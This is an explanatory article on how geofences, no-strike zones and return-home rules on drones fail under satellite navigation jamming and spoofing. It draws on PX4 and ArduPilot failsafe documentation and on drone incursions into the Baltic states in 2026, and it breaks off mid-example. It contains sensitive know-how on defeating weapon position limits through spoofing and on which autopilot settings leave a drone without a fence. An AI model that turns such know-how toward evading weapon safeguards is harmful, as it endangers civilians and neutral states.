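# Geofences and position-based limits on drones and weapons under satellite navigation jamming and spoofing

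## What is a position-based limit, and why does it depend on satellite navigation?

A position-based limit is a rule that restricts what a drone or other weapon may do according to where it is. Armed forces use such rules to keep armed drones out of neutral countries and away from hospitals or friendly troops, and to bring aircraft back when the radio link to the operator fails. Software on the drone applies the rule to a position it computes in flight, which on most drones comes mainly from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS): the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. An opponent can drown out the satellite signals with noise (jamming) or imitate them with counterfeit ones (spoofing). Both are routine in the war between Russia and Ukraine. They leave the rule in the software unchanged, but the position it relies on goes missing or becomes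 false.

### The kinds of limit

The usual way to build such a rule is a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates that software compares with the machine's computed position. PX4's *Geofence*, a manual page for the open-source autopilot software of that name, describes two versions. The simpler one is a cylinder around the home position, with a maximum radius and a maximum altitude. For anything more complicated the operator draws circles and polygons on a map and marks each as an area to stay inside or to stay out of. Military limits come in a few more varieties:

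- A keep-in area is a region the machine must not leave. A brigade's attack drones might have to stay within the ten-kilometre strip of front that the brigade holds.
- A keep-out area is a region the machine must not enter, such as the airspace of a neutral country beside a strike drone's route.
- A no-strike zone is an area or site that weapons must not hit, whether or not the drone may fly over it. A drone may be free to film a hospital from above and still have to hold fire on everything in its grounds.
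- An altitude limit sets a floor or a ceiling. A ceiling of 300 metres can keep small drones below the helicopters that use the same sector.
- A return-home rule is an automatic instruction to fly back to a stored home point after some trigger, usually the loss of the control link. A heavy quadcopter that loses its operator's signal over the front turns round and heads for its launch site.
- A time window permits flight or attack only between set hours, for example against a bridge during a night curfew. This is a rule about time, but it often accompanies a rule about place, and the drone may set its clock from the same satellites.

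Unlike an autopilot's fence, which tests where the aircraft is, a no-strike zone concerns where the weapon will land, so the target's coordinates have to be calculated first. A drone commonly does this by taking its own position and adding the direction and distance from its camera to the target. If its own position is off by 400 metres, the calculated target position is off by the same 400 metres, before counting any error in the camera angle.

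Someone has to set each of these limits before it takes effect. The *Geofence Failsafe Trigger* page in drone maker DeltaQuad's manual lists "disabled" as the default for both maximum radius and maximum altitude.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own location and the exact time of transmission. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Khan (2021), in *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, sets out the geometry, which gives one equation per satellite:

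Rᵢ = √[(X − xᵢ)² + (Y − yᵢ)² + (Z − zᵢ)²] + c·δ

Here Rᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is that satellite's location, (X, Y, Z) is the receiver's location, c is the speed of light and δ is the error of the receiver's clock. A drone does not carry an atomic clock, and a clock error of one microsecond shifts every measured distance by about 300 metres, so the receiver has to solve for δ as well as its location. With four unknowns (X, Y, Z and δ), it needs at least four satellites. Solving the equations gives accurate time as well as position. Khan gives the accuracy of the open civil GPS signal as 4.9 metres.

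The satellite signal is extremely faint when it reaches the ground. *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals (why GNSS is vulnerable)*, a set of slides from the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, compares receiving it to seeing a light bulb from 23,000 kilometres away. The satellite emits about 30 watts, and distance weakens the signal by a factor of about 10¹⁸. *The Legacy Signals and Power Spectral Density Diagrams*, from a Penn State course on GPS, puts the minimum power of the civil signal at the ground at −160 decibel-watts, or 10⁻¹⁶ watt. Thermal noise at room temperature, over the two megahertz or so that this signal occupies, is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ watt, roughly eighty times the signal's power. A receiver can find the signal under that noise only because each satellite repeats a code that the receiver already knows. The receiver shifts its own copy of the code in time until it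 lines up with the code in the incoming signal. Over many repetitions, the noise averages out and the signal accumulates.

Jamming defeats this by adding more noise than the averaging can remove, and it takes little power. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the engineering literature, cites a radius of 30 kilometres within which one watt can disrupt reception. One watt is about the most that a mobile phone emits. Terrain and antenna quality change that radius a lot, so it is better read as an order of magnitude. Jamming does not always remove position completely. In one experiment from the survey, a commercial receiver under two levels of strong jamming still produced a valid position 16% and 14% of the time. A jammed drone may therefore have scattered position fixes with long gaps between them.

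Spoofing exploits the known code, which anyone can look up and generate, and for decades the open civil signals carried no proof of origin. Galileo now authenticates its navigation data, though Khan points out that this protection did not extend to the distance measurements. Military signals are encrypted, which makes them much harder to fabricate, but Zeng and colleagues note that an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. A receiver that locks on to counterfeit signals solves the same four equations and obtains a false position or time, with no outward sign of trouble.

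The two attacks produce different kinds of error. As Zeng and colleagues put it, jamming increases random error and spoofing introduces a systematic bias. The spoofer has at least some choice over the direction of that bias, and this matters when the thing at stake is which side of a line the drone is on. (Soldiers also use "spoofing" for sending a drone false commands in its operator's name, as an officer does in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. That is an attack on the control link and leaves the satellite position alone.)

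### From sensors to action

A geofence uses a position estimate from the drone's estimator, software that combines the satellite position with data from the drone's other sensors. The main ones are accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation many times a second. The estimator can use these measurements to track the drone's movement from its last known position, but small errors add up and the estimate drifts. The estimator uses each satellite fix to correct this drift.

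How hard the fix pulls depends on how much the estimator trusts it. Most estimators are versions of the Kalman filter, which in one dimension reduces to

new estimate = prediction + K × (satellite fix − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the fix. Suppose the prediction is good to 10 metres and the fix to 5. Then K = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the estimate moves four-fifths of the way to the fix. But R is only an assumption about the quality of the fix. If a spoofed fix lies 50 metres from the prediction and arrives with the same assumed quality, the estimate moves 40 metres towards it at the first step and further with each one after, unless a plausibility check throws the fix out.

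PX4's *VehicleGlobalPosition (UORB message)* describes the data record that carries the result inside the autopilot as an estimate, "not the raw GPS measurement". The autopilot then checks the position against the boundary, following rules set out in a comment by Cyr and Gubler (2013) in *geofence.h*, a PX4 source code file. A point passes if it lies inside at least one keep-in area, outside every keep-out area, and between the minimum and maximum altitude. It also passes if no areas are configured. The check can use either the fused estimate or the satellite receiver's own output, and spoofing can falsify both. The code can also take altitude from a barometer, which needs no satellites, so an altitude limit can still work when an attack has made the horizontal limits unreliable.

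The last step is the drone's response to a breach. ROS's *GeofenceResult*, a message format for the Robot Operating System, a common software framework, lists six options: do nothing, warn, circle, return home, land, or terminate the flight. PX4's manual describes an immediate return as the more common choice. An aeroplane cannot stop at a line, so *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*, from the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, advises planning the fence around the path the aircraft will fly after the breach, which usually means a much larger fence. When the drone circles or returns home, it steers by the same position estimate that the fence checked, so if that estimate is wrong, the response will be wrong too.

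HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays an account by Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, of systems that navigate by matching camera images to stored maps. Zeng and colleagues' description of GNSS as the only viable source of precise, absolute position over long periods is therefore now too strong for drones in Ukraine. Whatever supplies the position, the system still compares the estimate with the fence and acts on the result.

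### The rule tests the estimate

Let p be the drone's true position and p̂ its position estimate. They differ by an error e:

p̂ = p + e

A commander who sets a keep-in area A wants the true position p to stay inside A, but the software can test only whether the estimated position p̂ is inside A. Let d be the distance from p to the nearest point of the boundary. If the error is smaller than d, p and p̂ are on the same side of the boundary, so the test gives the right answer. If the error is larger than d, the test may give the wrong answer, depending on the error's direction.

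The reliability of a position-based limit depends on the size and direction of the position error and on the drone's distance from the boundary. An error of five metres is harmless when a drone is two kilometres from a border. But if a drone has strayed one kilometre across the border and the error shifts its calculated position a kilometre and a half back towards home, its software calculates that it is still on the right side. A no-strike zone drawn tightly around a single building fails at errors that would matter little for a national border.

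Four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | True position | Position estimate | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit correctly applied | Permitted, or forbidden | On the same side of the boundary | The software acts, or refrains, as its owner intended |
| Missed breach | Forbidden | Permitted | No alarm and no action; the machine carries on |
| False breach | Permitted | Forbidden | The machine turns back, lands or ends its flight without cause |
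| No estimate | Either | None that the software accepts as valid | The check has nothing to test, and a failsafe takes over |

A failsafe is the action that software takes automatically when it loses a sensor, a link or an estimate. ROS's *VehicleGlobalPosition* message shows how software can represent the last row of the table. It has one flag for whether latitude and longitude are valid and another for altitude, so a drone can lose its horizontal position and still have a valid altitude.

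The missed breach is the most troublesome of the four because the software cannot distinguish it from a normal flight within the permitted area. Khan cites it as a known consequence of spoofing, which an attacker can use to bypass a geofence and make a drone violate a no-fly zone. Detecting it takes a person or system with information from outside the position estimate, most obviously the human operator.

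### Why the operator often cannot help

An operator with live video can notice that the view doesn't match the drone's estimated position, for example because a river is on the wrong side of a town, and can take over or abort. The map on the operator's screen is less useful because it normally shows the drone at that estimated position. Both the video and the map require a working link, and where satellite navigation fails in war, the link often fails too. The operator then can't receive data from the drone or send it commands, a condition known as communications denial.

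Satellite navigation and control links generally use different frequencies, so a jammer aimed at one need not affect the other. The two can still fail together because defenders attack both, since a drone can use either to reach its target. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports a post by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, saying that Kyiv has one electronic warfare "dome" that stops Russian Shahed attack drones from reaching targets by GPS and another that works against those under radio control. He is speaking for his own side's defences, but accounts of the Russian side are similar. The HuffPost article describes Russian systems that both disable GPS and cut the links between drones and their operators, and Zhluktenko adds that operators frequently lose the signal shortly before impact. Signal loss is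 more likely near a defended target because the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and far from its own operator's transmitter.

The risk estimate depends on whether the two failures are independent. Suppose satellite navigation fails on one flight in ten and the control link also fails on one flight in ten. If the failures were independent, both would happen on one flight in a hundred. If the same defended areas cause both, the figure could be close to one in ten.

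A drone's link to its operator and its satellite navigation don't always fail together. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without any radio signal to jam, so their operators can still see where the drones are going when satellite navigation is jammed. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. But a cable limits range, and the drones most likely to cross a border by mistake are long-range ones. A link can also fail while satellite navigation still works. In NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, a commander says Ukrainian drones lost their video on the way to Russian targets when Starshield, a satellite internet service funded by the Pentagon, dropped out.

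The operator of a long-range drone without a cable may stop controlling it well before the flight ends. An expert interviewed in *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes an operator who guides a drone to the target's area, where it then searches alone. He warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Once the link is gone, the operator cannot see such an error, send an abort command or correct the boundary.

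## How common are jamming and spoofing in war, and where have armed drones ended up?

Most public figures on satellite navigation interference come from airliners and ships, which broadcast the positions their receivers compute. Anyone with a suitable radio can collect these messages, which airliners send over a system called ADS-B and ships over one called AIS. Under jamming, the position quality in an aircraft's messages suddenly drops. Under spoofing, many aircraft or ships in one area appear to jump to places they could not have reached. The method works well over the Baltic Sea and much of the Middle East, where traffic is heavy, but it can't measure interference at the front in Ukraine because airliners have stayed out of Ukrainian airspace since February 2022.

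### Interference around the Baltic

Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, had occasional jamming and spoofing for several years. In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (2026), Lo, Liu and colleagues found from ADS-B records that regular spoofing began there around 9 November 2024.

Researchers at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland and the University of Colorado then set up listening stations around Gdańsk Bay and triangulated the sources of three attacks from the spring of 2025 to within about a kilometre. Jamming in March came from Baltiysk, the home port of Russia's Baltic Fleet. Jamming in April and spoofing in May came from near an antenna site at Okunevo, on the Kaliningrad coast. Both places are close to known electronic warfare units. This account comes from a 2025 Defense News article, which UNDEF reposted as *Los investigadores se centran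 en los orígenes de las interferencias GPS*.

The Gdynia researchers and GPSPATRON, a Polish company that makes interference detectors, also ran a detector on a research ship from 23 June to 14 October 2025. GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University's *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025) reports no interference for 83.2% of the time in late June and July, when the ship spent long periods 55 to 60 kilometres from the Kaliningrad coast. In those weeks the detector recorded more than four days of spoofing, including nearly 30 hours within one 48-hour stretch. The share of time without interference rose to about 97% in October, but by then the ship was in port. The team had found one signal to be up to 15 decibels (about thirty times) weaker in port than offshore, so the rise does not show that the interference had eased.

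In all the major episodes, the spoofed signal imitated GPS while other transmissions jammed GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou, leaving receivers with no other constellation to check the false GPS signal against.

The official figures for 2026 are more dramatic and harder to check. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said on 26 May 2026 that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36, and that their false signals reached 450 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he did not explain how the range was measured. Defense News reported the 36 antennas as 36 transmitters, but one transmitter can feed several antennas, so the count does not show how many separate spoofers there are. According to The Insider, a radius of 450 kilometres covers Riga, Warsaw, southern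 Estonia and all of Lithuania.

That radius probably applies to airliners and not to drones. Signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a transmitter on the ground from a receiver that is too low or too far away. The usual approximation for the greatest distance at which they have a line of sight is

d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. For a transmitter on a 30-metre mast and an airliner at 11,000 metres, d is about 450 kilometres. For a drone at 100 metres it is about 60. The limit isn't sharp. Jarosław Cydejko of Gdynia Maritime University has recorded spoofing at Gdańsk, which should lie behind the horizon, and once watched it end abruptly as a cold front came through. Still, the gap between 60 and 450 kilometres is so wide that a map made from airliners' data will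 greatly overstate the area in which a low-flying drone loses its position. An earlier Gdynia study found no correlation between the interference at its coastal sensor and the ADS-B maps.

Many of the Ukrainian drones that strayed in 2026 were heading for Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports near St Petersburg, 700 kilometres or more from Kaliningrad. If interference diverted them on the last part of the route, it most likely came from somewhere closer than Kaliningrad. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a study of ship positions, found recurrent patterns consistent with spoofing around both St Petersburg and Kaliningrad. The article that UNDEF reposted also cites an anonymous analyst who concluded from flight data that the jammer affecting Estonia was near St Petersburg.

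UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Investigating Europe's Space-Borne GNSS Interference* describes bursts of interference that hit the Baltic states, Finland and Norway simultaneously and must come from orbit. One possible cause is routine maintenance of a satellite whose operator has not noticed the effect.

### The Middle East and the Ukrainian front

The widest count of spoofing comes from ships. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched AIS messages from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a ship when it reported a position on land, a speed above 60 knots, or a position more than 5 kilometres from where its previous movement should have taken it. They then looked for places where many ships did this together and found 31 such hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence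 of spoofing. In total, they counted about 31,000 hours of physically implausible movement.

The Red Sea, the Strait of Hormuz, the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea are on the list. Spoofing was occurring in the Red Sea in January 2025, months before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground at the same location. In Hormuz, it was persistent more than a year before the 2026 Iran war. The count leaves out most subtler spoofing because of its 5-kilometre threshold. It would usually miss a false shift of one kilometre, which matters to a drone near a border.

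There are descriptions of interference on the Ukrainian front, but no comparable series of measurements. *NAVWAR Deployment at War*, an undated trade article from Defense Update, describes jammers that protect individual vehicles to a range of 600 to 1,000 metres, so at least some of the interference occurs in small zones that move with the vehicles. During Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, Russian jamming stopped many of its small drones from launching. Crews had to switch off much of the automation that depended on satellite positions and fly by camera instead. The article does not mention geofences, which are also automation of this kind, but a crew whose drone will not take off without a satellite fix has an obvious reason to disable whatever is stopping it.

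Jamming also made satellite-guided munitions less accurate. Defense Update names three American types: the Excalibur artillery shell, the GMLRS M31 rocket, and JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. All three worked well when Ukraine first used them but later performed worse, apparently because Russian forces developed countermeasures. The article gives no hit rates, so it doesn't show how large the decline was. It also suggests that the weapons sent to Ukraine may have lacked the protected military receivers that resist jamming and spoofing. If so, fully equipped versions could perform better than these did. The Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which have several ways of finding their position, were less affected.

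This weakens a no-strike zone even when nobody aims at a target inside it. Suppose a crew fires a guided shell at a military target 200 metres from a hospital. The target coordinates are outside the no-strike zone, so the shot passes the check. If the shell loses its satellite fix in flight, it may land in the hospital grounds.

### Where the drones went

Drones were going astray well before 2026, and most of the early known cases involved Russian drones. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) lists a Shahed that crashed in Latvia in September 2024 and two Gerberas, a lighter Russian type, that entered Lithuania in July 2025, one carrying explosives. All three had probably been heading for Ukraine.

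In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. The Associated Press article *Europe urgently needs to solve its Russian drone problem, Baltic officials say* reports that Russia denied targeting the country, while Polish officials suggested that the incursion was intentional. Twenty drones are harder to attribute to chance than one, although a shared error in their programmed routes or a spoofer affecting all of them could also send a whole group the same way.

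Ukraine also jams and spoofs satellite navigation, including in the "dome" over Kyiv. This interference may have caused some of the Russian drones to stray, though none of these accounts links a particular drone to it.

The first Ukrainian drone to stray into Estonia landed in a field in the south-east in August 2025. Many more followed in 2026, as Ukraine stepped up its attacks on the ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. The route there runs north, close to the Latvian and Estonian borders.

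On 23 March 2026 a drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania, and the country's radars had not detected it. Two days later another crashed in Latvia's Krāslava district, and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in north-eastern Estonia without disrupting electricity transmission. Ukraine had launched the two drones that reached Latvia and Estonia, but they flew in from Russia, and early reports such as CBS News' *Estonia and Latvia say Russian drones hit their NATO territory* called them Russian. On 29 March two drones crashed near Kouvola in Finland, and Finnish authorities confirmed that at least one was Ukrainian, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Two more crashed in Estonia on 31 March.

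The political damage came after 7 May, when a drone exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, in eastern Latvia, according to Defense News. The Kyiv Independent places the crash near the depot. Latvian officials avoided saying publicly where the drone had come from for several days, until Ukraine clarified the matter and apologised. The governing coalition was already divided over national security. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa dismissed her defence minister, lost a coalition partner and with it her majority, and announced on 14 May that she would resign.

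Drone warnings disrupted Helsinki's airport on 15 May. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had done this. *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (Hallam, 2026) reports that the drone entered from Russia at around noon and the pilot destroyed it with one missile at 12:14. Estonia's military said Russia was jamming and spoofing GPS heavily at the time. The next day an alert over a suspected Ukrainian drone sent people in Vilnius into shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament. At the end of the month a Russian drone hit a block of flats in Galați, Romania, and wounded two people.

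The incidents continued through the summer and autumn. In June, French jets shot down a drone over Latvia, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026). YAC News' *Nato jets battle Russian drones over Europe as eastern-flank incursions escalate* (2026) dates the first shootdown over Lithuania to September.

On the night of 11 November, at least four drones entered the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). NATO jets failed twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). One drone flew more than 300 kilometres from the area of Kaunas, in central Lithuania, across Latvia and into Estonia (UNN, *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone*). On 27 November, another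 drone briefly crossed into eastern Latvia while Russia was fending off an attack on the region around St Petersburg (Fakti.bg, *Another Violation of NATO Airspace*).

In December Martin Herem, by then Estonia's defence minister, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country that year, on 12 separate days (ERR News, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026). Six of them had come down in Estonia, including the one that the F-16 shot down. By comparison, he said, thousands of drones had attacked Russian targets near Estonia over the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one drone in fifty crossed the border. The true number of crossings may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

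### Why they crossed

Ukraine says Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said Ukraine's own investigations had proved this, Defense News reports. Kohv, in *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, agrees that Russian jamming and spoofing are the main reason drones end up in the Baltic states. But he calls the claim that Russia systematically takes them over and redirects them "likely exaggerated", and thinks that in most cases the interference only caused navigation errors.

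Measurements of the spoofing fit Kohv's view better, though they can't settle individual cases. Lo and colleagues found that spoofers in Russia broadcast false tracks, often circles or polygons between 2 and 11 kilometres across. An affected receiver computes that it is moving along such a track, wherever it really is. Outside Kaliningrad the tracks changed little over time. One near Smolensk had a speed of about 200 kilometres an hour, close to the 185 at which a Shahed cruises and far below an airliner's 900. Lo and colleagues infer that the intended victims are fixed-wing drones and cruise missiles. (Elsewhere they give the Smolensk speed as 200 knots, or 370 kilometres an hour, so the match with a Shahed may be looser than it looks.)

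Spoofing with a fixed track of this kind defends an area by ruining navigation within it. It works poorly for directing a specific drone into a chosen country, because the spoofer would need to know where the drone was and where its autopilot was steering it.

But a spoofer can push many drones in the same direction without tracking any of them. If a transmitter near Ust-Luga made every receiver in range compute a position 20 kilometres too far east, the autopilots would correct the error by turning west, towards Estonia, a few dozen kilometres away. Russian officers might choose that direction to protect the port, to cause trouble in Estonia, or both, and the drones would fly the same path in each case. A comment in RUSI's *What to know about Russia's GPS jamming operation in Europe* (2025) describes the interference as at first a way of protecting Russian infrastructure, and says the authorities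 came to see disruption abroad as a useful second effect.

Simple drift could account for many of the crossings. A jammed drone that flies at 185 kilometres an hour without correcting for a crosswind of 5 metres per second would be nearly 30 kilometres off course after 300 kilometres. That is more than enough to cross a border that its route follows closely. Most of the crossings into Estonia lasted only minutes, and at that speed a drone flies about 15 kilometres in five minutes.

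Ukrainian planners may also have a reason to route drones close to the Estonian border. Herem says that Russia avoids firing in Estonia's direction, which makes drones near the border hard to shoot down, and that planners take air defences into account when they program routes. A route that close to the border would leave little room for navigation error.

The drone that crossed three countries on 11 November is hard to explain by drift, and Herem says nobody can give a substantiated explanation for its flight. He lists human or technical error in the drone's settings, electronic attack, and physical damage from Russian air defences as possible causes of the crossings in general. Some European officials have wondered whether the drones were autonomous and picked the wrong targets, but Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told Schifrin and Kopelev of PBS that the two drones examined were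 not of that type.

Hindustan Times reports that Moscow accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks. Russia's foreign intelligence service also claimed that Ukrainian drone troops were already stationed at Latvian bases, which the Kyiv Independent calls unsubstantiated. Ukraine says it never asked for permission to use allied airspace and that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland never gave it.

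Herem's comparison is the best evidence against a regular corridor through Estonia. If crossing Estonia helped drones avoid Russian defences, planners would probably send more than one in fifty that way, and for longer than a few minutes. Poor radar coverage at low altitude weakens this argument somewhat, and the argument can't rule out an occasional deliberate shortcut. The wreckage is also inconclusive. Herem says only that the surviving parts do not disprove Ukraine's statement that it avoids Estonian airspace.

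A drone's flight log could distinguish between most of these explanations. After jamming, the log would show the satellite position dropping out and the drone continuing to estimate its position without it. After spoofing, it might show an apparently valid satellite position that disagreed with the drone's compass and airspeed. After a planning mistake, it would show accurate navigation along the wrong route. Governments have released little such data. Lithuania withheld even the type of drone that crashed in March, and Braže said that further details of the Latvian examination were classified. Sybiha's statement gives the conclusion of Ukraine's investigations but not the data behind it.

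None of these officials or articles mentions whether the drones carried a geofence along the border. Kyiv says that it never routes attacks through allied airspace, and Braže says that Latvia has told Ukrainian officials its airspace is off limits. Both statements are about the planned route. A drone can have a planned route that stays inside Russia but no stored boundary, and then nothing on board would react if it strayed into Latvia. If the drones carried a geofence, spoofing or jamming may have stopped it from working. In some of the crossings that lasted only minutes, a geofence may have worked as intended and turned the drone back after it crossed the border.

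## What happens to area limits and return-home rules when the satellite signal is jammed?

When jamming cuts off its satellite fixes, a drone flies normally for a few seconds by dead reckoning, updating its last known position from its speed, heading and elapsed time. The error grows, and unless another sensor limits it, the autopilot soon declares the position estimate invalid. The drone then cannot check whether it is inside the geofence or navigate to its home point.

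Few makers of military drones publish what their software does when the satellite signal is jammed, but the two big open-source autopilot projects, ArduPilot and PX4, do. *Copter-4.7.0 released!* announces version 4.7.0 as ArduPilot's stable software for multicopters, and PX4 marks v1.18 as a stable release. PX4's online manual also covers some features due in v2.0.

### How long the estimate lasts

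According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, PX4 declares an aircraft's position invalid when too much time passes without a measurement of speed or horizontal position. These measurements can come from satellite fixes, an airspeed sensor or optical flow, which uses a downward camera to measure how fast the ground is passing. The default limit is five seconds, according to a user's post about v1.15 on PX4's forum, *Failsafe Triggered*. A multicopter flying at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time. On multicopters, PX4 also declares the position invalid when its estimate of the position error exceeds a threshold.

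ArduPilot's extended Kalman filter (EKF) compares the drone's sensors and scores the compass, position and velocity from 0 (trustworthy) to 1 (untrustworthy). A score rises when the sensors disagree, for example when the satellite position jumps but the accelerometers register no acceleration. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the failsafe triggers when two of the three scores are above a threshold for one second. After a complete loss of GPS, the scores take a while to climb. According to ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, the drone flies normally for 7 to 10 seconds during this time, which is 105 to 150 metres at 15 metres per second.

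These limits are hard to set well. The forum user's drone kept going into a "blind land" although its receiver seemed to work. Raising the limit from five seconds to ten made this rarer, but the drone then began circling when it should have hovered. *Astro SB010*, a bulletin from the drone maker Freefly Systems, warned that over-strict GPS thresholds in one firmware version could make a drone land unexpectedly during a mission or a return, even without jamming. The company told customers not to fly beyond visual range until it had fixed the fault. A looser threshold avoids such false alarms but lets a drone with a real fault fly further before the failsafe reacts.

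If jamming is intermittent, a few good fixes may be enough to restore the position estimate. The drone's response then depends on how far the failsafe has progressed. Once an ArduPilot multicopter has started to return by dead reckoning, it keeps returning even if GPS recovers. PX4 v1.18 checks the number of working satellite receivers, and the owner can choose whether the drone returns or lands when this check fails. The drone resumes its mission if the receivers recover during the short pause before that action, but once the action has started, it continues to return or land even if they recover.

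### What becomes of the fence

If an ArduPilot multicopter loses its satellite lock in flight and the estimator failsafe triggers, ArduPilot disables the fence. ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence* gives the same warning for the simple circular fence around the home point. A drone that is flying itself also switches to landing. According to the manual, the software can no longer determine the drone's position, and landing stops the drone from travelling far outside the fence.

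Landing the drone replaces the fence as a limit on where it can fly, but only if the owner keeps the failsafe's default setting. If the owner sets the failsafe to hold altitude or only report the fault, the drone stays in the air without a fence.

ArduPilot does the opposite when altitude is missing. According to ArduPilot's *Fences*, if a drone has a limit on its height above the terrain and can't work out that height in flight, the software treats the limit as breached. One likely reason for the difference is that a breach often triggers a return home, which is still possible when only the height is missing but not when the drone has lost its horizontal position.

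PX4's safety page doesn't describe what the fence check does when the position is invalid. On many fixed-wing aircraft, PX4 never strictly invalidates the position while the airspeed sensor works, however old the last satellite fix, because airspeed readings keep restarting the timeout. The fence therefore keeps working, but it uses a position estimate that gets steadily worse.

The main cause is wind. An airspeed sensor measures speed through the air, and the estimator has to add the wind to get speed over the ground. Without satellites or a view of the ground, it relies mainly on its last estimate of the wind. If the wind then changes by 2 metres per second, the position error grows by 7.2 kilometres an hour. After two hours, an aircraft could be 14 kilometres over a border while its software still places it on the permitted side. PX4 has a separate failsafe that acts when the estimated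 error exceeds a limit the owner sets, but only while the aircraft is flying a mission or circling in a hold. In other modes it only gives a warning.

If any of the long-range drones that strayed into the Baltic states had a geofence and was navigating by airspeed under jamming, it could have crossed the border without triggering the geofence.

### What replaces the return home

An autopilot that cannot return home falls back on an action that needs less information. In PX4, a return needs a valid position on the map and a stored home point. If either is missing, PX4 tries to land, which needs only a local position estimate that tracks movement from a nearby starting point. Optical flow can supply this estimate. If the drone has no position estimate at all, it descends without controlling where it comes down.

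| Aircraft | Situation when the position is lost | Replacement action |
|---|---|---|
| PX4 multicopter | A pilot is flying it with position hold | Holds altitude while the pilot steers |
| PX4 multicopter | It is flying a mission, or the pilot's link is down | Returns if it can, otherwise lands, otherwise descends |
| PX4 fixed-wing aircraft | Same, and it can neither return nor land | Circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, then descends |
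| ArduPilot multicopter | It is flying a mission or returning home | Lands, unless the owner has chosen to hold altitude or only report |
| ArduPilot aeroplane with vertical take-off | It is hovering in a mode that needs position, including return | Holds altitude while the pilot steers |

In the last case, the owner cannot choose the action. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* page for aeroplanes, the pilot is expected to fly the aircraft home by hand. When a multicopter lands, ArduPilot also lets the pilot control the tilt to steer away from a roof or a road. Neither is possible if the link is also down.

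Returning home after a lost link works well when a hill or distance has cut the drone off from its operator, because the drone still receives satellite signals. When jamming blocks both the link and the satellite signals, the lost-link rule still triggers a return, but the drone can't navigate home without a position. If several failsafes conflict, PX4 takes the most severe action, and it ranks landing above returning, so the drone lands if one failsafe triggers a return and another a landing. PX4 also normally holds position for a few seconds before it acts, so the operator can step in. Holding also requires a position, and if the drone can't hold, it moves straight to a more severe action.

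Where the drone ends up depends partly on whether it loses its link to the pilot or its satellite fix first. If the link fails first, deep in enemy territory, the drone flies toward home until it reaches a jammed strip along the front. There it loses its position and lands, quite possibly beside the enemy troops running the jammer. If the satellite fix fails first, the pilot can steer by camera and may get the drone out of the jammed area. If the link also fails before the drone gets out, it comes down wherever it is.

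Operators of long-range drones can avoid some of this by telling the autopilot to ignore a lost link. PX4 allows this for each flight mode separately. If the link is lost, the drone then continues its mission without an operator instead of returning home.

Jamming can also disable a battery safeguard. PX4 can compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, and start the return early if the drone is far away. Without a valid position or home point, this check never triggers and gives no warning. A simpler check of the battery's charge still works, but it doesn't account for distance.

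### How far a drone drifts

Suppose a multicopter is 4 kilometres from its launch site, inside a circular keep-in area with a 5-kilometre radius. Jamming leaves it unable to determine its position, and the link is down. Its owner has set the failsafe to hold altitude, hoping the drone will wait in place until the jamming ends.

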